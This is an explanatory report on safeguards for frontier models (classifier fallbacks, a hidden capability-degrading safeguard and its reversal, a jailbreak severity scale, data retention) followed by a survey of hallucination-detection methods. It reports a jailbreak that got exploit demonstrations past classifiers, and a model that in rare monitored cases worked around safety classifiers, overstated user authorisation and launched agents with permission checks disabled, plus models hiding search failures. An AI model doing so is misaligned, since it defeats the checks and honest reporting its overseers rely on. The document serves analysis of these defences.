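This safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to build the infrastructure for training them or design the chips they run on. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which stated that users would not see the safeguard and that Fable would not fall back to another model. The safeguard would instead make Fable less effective at the task, which it could do by altering the prompt, adding a pattern to the model's activations, or applying a small trained change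 to its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic was concerned that Fable could help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards. The company's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction would also affect companies willing to break those terms.

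These are reasons to restrict the requests. The argument for hiding the restriction is that a visible fallback helps people get around it. Engineers at a rival company have the skill and the motive to keep rewording a request, and a notice would show them which attempts failed. If the answers get worse without a notice, the engineers have to work out whether the system weakened the answers or the model was never good at the task. The restriction also affected few requests, so few honest users would have received worse answers.

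This argument is weak because Anthropic had announced the safeguard in the system card, so rivals knew to look for it. A well-funded company could give the same tasks to several models and compare the results, but a lone researcher would be less likely to do so. Hidden weakening may therefore mislead the people who pose the least risk.

Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers in order to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. He believed this was the first such intervention the company had announced. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter post by a researcher who builds open models, accepted the visible filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. It called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic had not simply built a classifier to route AI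 research requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic showed users when a classifier for distillation had triggered, even though people who attempt distillation are also competitors with a reason to evade the safeguards. The risk of evasion therefore can't fully explain why the same visibility was unacceptable for AI development. Interconnects concluded that the safeguard for AI development looked more like protection of Anthropic's market position.

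The estimate of 0.03% also understates the harm, because it counts the requests the system would weaken but not the users who would have to wonder whether the system had weakened their answers. After a poor answer on model training, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether Fable had failed or the system had weakened the answer. The Interconnects author no longer trusted Fable for professional work. Hidden weakening also makes false positives harder to correct, since users can't report a flag they don't know about.

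On June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the system card. Requests about frontier model development would now fall back to an Opus model, as other flagged requests did. Willison attributes the reversal to widespread outrage among researchers.

The revision addressed the objection to secrecy but kept the restriction. The new text describes a narrow classifier that should not affect most AI research, and still cites the ban on developing competing models. A later heading in the card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", which does little to reduce the suspicion Interconnects raised.

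### The Amazon report and the suspension

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in export controls on frontier models and advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to establish their users' nationality.

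The order followed the report in which Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* relays a Wall Street Journal account that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior US officials.

Anthropic argued that the finding gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. The result for Opus 4.8 matters most because Fable would have passed flagged requests to that model, so on these tasks an attacker gained nothing by getting past the classifier instead of triggering it.

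The opposing argument is that Fable's classifiers should have blocked the demonstration code. The detailed policy that Anthropic published after the redeployment lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that the classifiers should block. By that wording, the code appears to fall outside Anthropic's safety margin of probably harmless requests, although Anthropic described the finding as routine defensive work within that margin.

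Anthropic's comparison also covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A technique that gets past a classifier on an easy task might work on a harder one, where Fable is much more capable than Opus. Anthropic doesn't describe testing this directly by trying the technique on tasks that weaker models fail. It reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have gaps, and the public evidence supports the view that Amazon found one. But it doesn't show that the gap gave an attacker any new ability.

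Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5, which had been unavailable for longer than it had been on sale, returned on July 1.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but it also produces more false positives in coding. The 99% figure doesn't measure how often the classifier would block a new technique. Anthropic says that in a very small share of cases the model may still provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

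### A scale for jailbreaks

Companies and governments had no agreed way to grade the severity of a jailbreak, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The policy Anthropic published with the draft sorts cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
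| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, trial attacks on a client's systems | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow |

The high-risk activities are part of a security professional's ordinary work. Whether one is a legitimate test or a crime depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier can't establish that from the text, so Anthropic blocks the activities in both cases.

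The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to find the good parts.
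- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. It scores 0 if it works on a single vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

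The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody could fix it soon, or if it became more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak. If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a very serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same behaviour today would be rated zero, because every scanner detects the vulnerability and the model would add nothing.

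The scale would largely settle the argument over the Amazon report in Anthropic's favour. If weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain was 0, and the other three axes wouldn't count. The technique might also work on harder tasks, but that wouldn't affect the score unless somebody tested it. This approach is reasonable for ranking a long list of findings by demonstrated harm, but less reassuring for a government deciding whether to leave a model online before testing is finished.

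Because severity is measured against existing tools, a jailbreak of Fable becomes less severe whenever another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The lower rating is correct, since the jailbreak now adds less danger, but no one has improved a safeguard. If every developer judged its own gaps this way, each could cite the others' models to justify a lower rating.

Anthropic has said it would begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

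### A narrower biology block

Fable's broad biology block lasted until August 7, when Anthropic introduced a classifier retrained on a rewritten constitution. Biology fallbacks fell by 85% across Anthropic's products combined, but the benefit varied by type of question. People asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology should see far fewer fallbacks, and clinicians can use Fable for more of their questions.

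Researchers gained much less. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the classifier still blocks dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic also lists molecular design and concedes that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It plans to offer professionals in these fields trusted access, which involves checking who they are before lifting the safeguards.

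Flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A better fallback model gives better answers to users who were flagged by mistake, but also to those who were flagged correctly. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable and can't help a malicious user as much. The company has to reassess this each time it upgrades the fallback model, because the protection comes from the capability gap between the two models.

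### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, again with a less restricted version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models describes a cybersecurity check that combines a probe with a language model, like Cunningham and colleagues' final system. The training data gave more weight to long agentic tasks, where Anthropic expects widespread abuse.

Fable 5.1 may now search source code for vulnerabilities, but its classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, which have been converted into machine instructions that are hard for people to read. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so the type of file is some evidence of who is asking. However, some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

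Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the underlying model had improved, so a missed violation would give an attacker more help than before. One test used vulnerabilities that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox, without several of the browser's usual defences. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5.

To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to identify the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1's classifiers also flagged essentially all the examples in a test set of harmful requests.

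Another test covered requests to find vulnerabilities, sampled from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had flagged. The sample omits requests the probes missed, and a language model graded the rest. The results are therefore better evidence of progress between versions than of the error rate on all traffic.

Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but this does not rule out one rated high severity on the company's own scale. In the system card, Anthropic describes the model's safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to jailbreak.

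A block may also fail to stop an agent, because the model can look for another way to finish its task. The system therefore still has to monitor the steps that follow a block. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. This behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic found that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no separate goal.

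Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division, in which Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and organisations can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic had recently expanded its verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity.

### Test scores from two models

Fallback makes it harder for outsiders to know which model they have tested. Interconnects pointed out when Fable launched that the public would not necessarily get its published scores, since some prompts would go to Opus 4.8. In the pseudonymous test of 120 exam questions, automatic fallback would have sent Opus the 43 questions that Fable's classifier blocked, more than a third of the test. If Fable alone would have got 95% right and Opus 85%, the tester would have seen a combined score of about 91%.

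The same problem affects safety tests. A researcher who sends Fable harmful questions about biology and counts the refusals may be measuring how often Opus refuses.

When fallback is visible, an evaluator can tell which answers came from Fable. Anthropic returns a reason when it blocks an API request, and the response records any fallback the developer has turned on. The evaluator can then report two scores, or leave out the questions that Fable didn't answer. The hidden safeguard left no such record, so from June 9 until the reversal, anyone testing Fable's ability to develop AI systems couldn't tell whether they were seeing the full model or a weakened one. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions of its models without certain safeguards, so this mainly affected researchers with ordinary access.

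For cybersecurity, Anthropic avoids mixed scores by testing Mythos with its safeguards off. It reports no separate results for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers fired consistently in all these tests, which made the system perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

### Thirty days of records

Before Fable 5, some business customers could use Claude under a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the replies. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic made 30-day retention mandatory for all traffic on models of this class, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

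Anthropic wanted the records to help detect attacks spread over many requests. Stored traffic also lets the company look for new jailbreaks its classifiers missed and harmless requests they flagged.

Fable 5's data retention policy is a problem for customers whose privacy rules or legal duties forbid suppliers from keeping their data. Windows Report noted in June that Microsoft had restricted access to the model over the policy. Customers with these restrictions could still use older Claude models under their existing agreements.

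The requirement still applied to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, but Anthropic has begun to offer alternatives. Its policy page, *Covered Models*, describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated monitoring with the option to store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the company's claim that this can protect customers as well as zero retention does, while still letting Anthropic act against malicious use.

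The new arrangement is rolling out in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. The real-time classifiers still check that traffic, but Anthropic doesn't store the exchanges, so it can't search them later for violations the classifiers missed.

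## Checking whether an answer is true

The classifiers described so far are built to detect harm, so a reply that cites a nonexistent court case can pass all of them. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Catching such errors requires other methods, which don't all check the same property.

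### True, supported and stated with the right confidence

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how much annual leave staff get. The assistant retrieves a handbook page that lists 25 days. The company raised the allowance to 28 last month, but nobody updated the page.

| Reply | True? | Supported by the handbook? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You get 25 days." | No | Yes | Reasonable, because handbooks are usually right |
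| "You get 28 days." (a guess) | Yes | No | Too high |
| "I'm not sure, but it could be 28 days." (a guess) | Yes | No | About right |

A program that compares replies with the handbook will pass the false answer and flag both true ones. The accuracy of a model's confidence is harder to check because it can be measured only over many replies. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements it gives as 80% certain are true.

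Researchers use the word "hallucination" for different kinds of failure, so two benchmarks can classify the same sentence differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that a reply can be incorrect relative to a source, the real world or an instruction. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts only statements that lack support, and leaves out faulty arithmetic and failed searches. OpenAI counts factual errors of any kind in its main test.

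### Checking claim by claim

A long reply usually mixes true and false statements, so the most thorough method checks each claim separately. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual pipeline. One model splits each sentence into claims, a search tool fetches evidence for each claim, and another model labels the claim as supported or not supported. FActScore (2023) did this for short biographies, using Wikipedia as the evidence. SAFE (2024) used Google and ran five searches per claim.

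*CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921. Splitting the sentence at "and" leaves a second claim that begins with "He". The pronoun alone doesn't identify Einstein, so the system replaces "He" with his name before it searches.

A check can seem to confirm a false claim. For example, a search result that lists Einstein as the 1921 Nobel laureate would seem to confirm that he received the prize in 1921, but the Nobel committee held back that year's prize and awarded it to him in November 1922.

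SAFE is prone to this kind of mistake because it reads only search engine snippets. Fan and colleagues point out that an ambiguous snippet can make a false claim look true, and that SAFE may reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page. Their checker opens the full pages and PDFs, selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient.

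To test it, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling just over 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. SAFE agreed with the students' consensus about whether the source supported the claim 81.8% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 87.9% for the new checker. The two students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The gap between SAFE and the new checker is about seven claims, all from one subject, so the ranking is tentative. All three automatic methods scored 94% or more on the simpler question of whether the cited source was real and correctly identified, so a check for invented court cases is much easier to build than a check for misread ones.

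Models seem fairly reliable at splitting a reply into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 replies. Only one claim misstated the reply, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. But each additional claim gives the checker another chance to be wrong. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) argues that splitting helps only when the system finds the right evidence for each claim and labels the claims reliably, and can otherwise make the final verdict worse.

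Many business assistants answer from documents that the operator supplies, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. The checker only has to test whether the reply follows from those documents, so it needs no web search. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a system that splits the answer into claims without seeing the documents, so that their wording can't influence how it phrases the claims. It compares each claim with short overlapping sections of the text, then with the whole text. If any claim is unsupported, the system flags the entire answer.

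That rule is strict. Fan and colleagues' ten replies contained about 12 claims each. If a checker wrongly rejected 2% of supported claims, and its errors were independent, it would flag about a fifth of 12-claim replies in which every claim was supported.

Checking is also expensive. Fan and colleagues' checker took about as long as OpenAI's web search and cost a third as much, but it still has to search, read and judge for every claim. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. This is practical for a legal brief or a sample of replies, but hardly for every chat message as it streams.

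### Asking the model several times

A cheaper idea needs no outside source. If the model is making up an answer, it may make up a different one next time. Kuhn and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues applied it to detecting hallucinations in 2024. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of this kind, describes the steps:

1. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks each token.
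2. Another model compares the answers. It groups two answers together only if each one implies the other, so "1932" and "It opened in 1932" belong together.
3. The system calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over them.

If a share *p* of the answers falls into each group, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Suppose a model is asked ten times when a small museum opened, and it answers 1932 five times, 1934 three times and 1929 twice. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30. Ten answers of 1932 would give 0, so the system would treat the answer as safe even if the museum opened in 1936.

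The method works best on short questions with one right answer. Obeso and colleagues tested it on trivia questions from TriviaQA, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct answers. It caught 75% of the wrong answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 55% of those from the larger Llama-3.3-70B. When the models wrote long replies full of names and dates, a version adapted for such text caught only 27% and 39% of the fabricated details, respectively.

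How often models repeat their mistakes varies widely with the task. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from a small Llama model and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) used the looser standard of identical meaning on seven datasets. The share of hallucinations repeated with the same meaning in every sample ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents, where comparing meanings is therefore nearly useless for detecting hallucinations.

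Token probabilities can help identify some of these cases, since a model may repeat an answer while giving it fairly low probability each time. On six of the seven datasets, typical token uncertainty was higher for repeated hallucinations than for repeated correct answers. However, depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the repeated hallucinations had lower uncertainty than the median repeated correct answer. An uninformative signal would put about 50% below that median, so token uncertainty added nothing on the worst dataset.

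*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* tries to remove the problem by training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. This can't help when the model makes an error without being uncertain. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors stubborn and proposes detecting them from the model's gradients instead of its answers. Rephrasing the question may expose other errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* separates errors that disappear when the question is reworded without changing its meaning from errors that recur under every wording. Repeating the same prompt can't tell these apart.

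An operator's instructions can also cause consistent errors. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 would sometimes assert that the moon landing was faked when the system prompt steered it towards that claim, although it had identified the claim as false in its reasoning. Repeating the question under the same system prompt would be unlikely to reveal this kind of error.

False alarms come from the opposite case. Ten correct answers to "Name a river in France" could produce ten groups and the maximum entropy.

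The method can also miss invented details when it is adapted to long replies. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores one claim at a time by comparing it with 25 other replies to the same prompt. Each reply may support the claim, contradict it or be neutral, and the score is the entropy over those three groups. But if a model invents a detail that none of the other replies mentions, all 25 are neutral and the entropy is 0, the same as if they had all supported it.

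Generating ten samples also takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one, not counting the comparisons. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor that uses less compute, semantic entropy probes, which estimate the result from the model's activations without drawing the samples. According to Obeso and colleagues, the probes are somewhat less accurate than sampling.

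### Reading the activations

Obeso and colleagues train a probe to predict errors directly rather than through entropy. For each token, the probe estimates the probability that it belongs to an invented entity, such as a name, date or citation, so it can flag a false detail while the model is still generating text.

Claude Sonnet 4 with web search produced the training labels by marking the entities in thousands of long replies and looking up each one. The simplest probe only reads the activations of one layer near the end of the model. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model's weights. These additions can alter what the model writes, so the team added a penalty for such changes.

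They tested both on 2,000 prompts that asked for long, detailed answers, and on medical conversations that were not in the probes' training data. The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B. Each figure is the share of hallucinated entities the detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

| Detector | Long factual replies | Medical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% |
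| Simple probe | 65% | 65% |
| Probe with added weights | 72% | 71% |

This is a clear improvement and takes very little computation to run, but a 10% false positive rate is high for text with many entities. If 100 of 1,000 entities were fabricated, the best probe would catch 72 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the others, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct. The team considers the probes too unreliable for production use.

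Some of the detector's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling system found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the details they had not changed. A person who checked 50 entities by hand agreed with the labels on 84% of them.

An entity probe can also miss a false relation between real things. For example, "Marie Curie discovered penicillin" is false, but both the person and the drug are real. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit, although their probes did unexpectedly well on mathematics problems, which contain no entities to check. The probes may therefore respond to something broader than made-up names.

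A probe trained on one model worked nearly as well on text from the other four. An operator without access to the activations of the model it rents could therefore run the text through a smaller open model and read the activations there, at extra cost. Probes generally did worse on text from larger models. The researchers suggest that a large model's text may include facts that a smaller model did not learn.

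### Letting the model say "I don't know"

All these methods catch an error after the model has started to make it. A model could also decline to answer when it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have in effect trained models not to decline, because the usual tests reward guessing.

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. That is never worse than abstaining, however small *p* is. Suppose a wrong answer instead costs *k* points. Guessing then pays on average only if:

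p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three points, it should answer when it is more than 75% sure.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists well-known benchmarks that give no credit for uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues want the maintainers of these benchmarks to change the scoring, because they think adding more hallucination tests will achieve little while the main leaderboards still reward guesses. Their diagnosis is convincing, but leaderboards are only part of the incentive to guess. *Fundamental Limits* also points out that the people whose ratings train models often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

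Abstaining also requires some sign that the model doesn't know, and hedging in its answers is a poor one. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones, and 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong. Some of the questions left out essential context, such as who or what they referred to. Models tried to answer 471 such questions but stated an assumption or noted the missing context in only 27 of them.

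An operator can use a system outside the model to withhold doubtful answers. Obeso and colleagues had their system replace an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. They tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without the system, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Withholding doubtful answers made the remaining ones more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers.

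### Deleting claims until the rest can stand

Refusing a whole answer is wasteful if only one sentence is doubtful. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed deleting only the doubtful claims, using conformal calibration to set the cut-off. The same technique can set a classifier's threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the full rule.

Every claim gets a confidence score, and the system keeps those that reach the cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the operator takes past replies whose claims people have already labelled true or false. An invented reply might look like this:

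| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The museum is in Leeds | 0.95 | Yes |
| It charges no entrance fee | 0.90 | Yes |
| It opened in 1932 | 0.80 | No |
| It has a collection of clocks | 0.70 | Yes |

Removing every false claim from this reply takes a cut-off above 0.80, which also removes the true claim about the clocks. The operator works out the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim from each labelled reply, then sorts these values from lowest to highest. With 99 labelled replies and a target of 90%, the operator uses the 90th value as the cut-off for new replies. A new reply from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after the deletions.

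An empty reply contains no false claims, so a filter that uses a poor confidence score can meet its target for false claims by deleting almost everything. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that the quality of the remaining text depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones and on how many false claims the model originally made.

Later versions change what the target means. *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks descriptions of images, limits the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. Over 100 replies with ten claims each, a target of 90% error-free replies permits about ten replies with any number of errors, while a 10% limit on the share of false claims would permit one error in every reply.

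Deletion also works badly when claims depend on each other, as in a calculation, where removing one step leaves the next without a basis. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a later method, coherent factuality, that maps which claims follow from which and keeps only coherent sets of claims. The method assumes that somebody can supply a correct map. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards complete answers with high enough scores instead of deleting claims from a finished text. It reports more useful answers than deletion gives at a similar level of factuality, especially when the claims depend heavily on one another.

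A target of 90% is also an average over all kinds of questions, so a system could do better than that on geography and much worse on medicine. In 2024, Cherian and colleagues extended the method to give guarantees for separate groups of prompts.

Finally, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an automated verifier decides which claims count as factual, so the 90% and 95% targets are for factuality as judged by the verifier. The experiment used 60 questions, enough to demonstrate the method but too few to estimate a 5% failure rate with any precision.

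### How often current models are wrong

The best-known current measure for models without search is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining, the kind of scoring Kalai and colleagues ask for. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0 out of 100. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a version without the easiest questions.

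Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because the denominator leaves out every question the model got right. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly. With a net score of 67, it must be wrong on about 12%, and it abstains or answers only partly on the other 9%. Fable's hallucination rate is therefore 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%, which means that when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains or answers partly.

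Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% at its medium reasoning setting. Voss describes this as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, which implies that Carbon is wrong on at most about 2% of all questions. However, it answers fewer questions correctly than Fable. These figures make Carbon a better choice than Fable for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and possibly at a lower ratio. A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on this measure.

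Newer models don't always make fewer errors. 凤凰网's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate at 59%, up from 50% for the previous version. It gives 11% for Carbon, so the reasoning setting may make a large difference. Anthropic saw a similar but smaller change in Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score hardly changed, but a user who needs to avoid errors would be slightly worse off.

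HalluHard is the most demanding recent test of replies written with search. In its 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, the model has to cite a source for each factual claim. Outside programming, a claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, failed on about 60% of claims without search and about 30% with it. Other models have since replaced it as the leaders, and their failure rates are probably lower.

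| Test and model | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 | Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | about 57% |
| AA-Omniscience, GPT-6.2 Astra | The same | 59% |
| AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | The same | 4% |
| HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 without search | Claims with a missing or unsupportive source | about 60% |
| HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with search | The same | about 30% |

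Error rates are far lower on easier tests. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, even without browsing, on LongFact, whose topics are covered thoroughly on the web. GPT-5 with search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of that benchmark's own answers may be wrong. A model's error rate thus depends more on how obscure the questions are than on almost any feature a developer would advertise.

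Error rates also depend on whether claims or replies are counted. Aigazine reports that OpenAI found incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but a major error in 5.8% of its replies. These figures are compatible, because if each reply made seven claims and errors were independent, a 0.8% error rate per claim would put at least one error in about 5.5% of replies.

Repetition has a similar effect. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models answer easy questions correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). A score like this can reflect very rare errors, because a model that was right 99.9% of the time would answer a question correctly 100 times in a row only about 90% of the time.

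OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It checked whether the new reply contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose difficult cases. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who complain that the system card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

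Search tools can fail, and a model may not disclose it. OpenAI gave models tasks that needed search while the tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't disclose that. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The improvement may not have lasted. 凤凰网 reports from OpenAI's later system card that GPT-6.2 Astra made things up in 23.0% of such cases when called through the API, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor.

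### Bad sources, missing sources and misleading selections

A real source may be wrong, as the leave handbook was. A check against supplied documents passes the error because it only tests whether the answer matches them. HalluHard would not count the error as a hallucination either, since the citation is real and supports the claim. An operator can compare several sources, but websites copy from each other, so ten pages may repeat one mistake. For a business assistant, the main remedy is to keep the documents up to date.

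Some true claims appear in no source, such as a detail about a small town or an event from this morning. Claim checkers tend to label these claims unsupported. Obeso and colleagues treated entities with insufficient evidence as hallucinated when they trained their probes, so the probes may have learned to respond partly to obscurity. An operator could show such claims with a note that it found no evidence for them, which would be more accurate than calling them false.

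A reply can also mislead without making a false claim. Suppose a user asks about a drug trial, and the reply correctly states that the drug halved strokes but omits that it doubled serious bleeding. Checking the reply against sources or asking the model the same question ten times may not reveal the omission, because each claim has a source and the answers may all agree. Deleting doubtful claims can cause such an omission if the system assigns lower confidence to the side effect than to the benefit.

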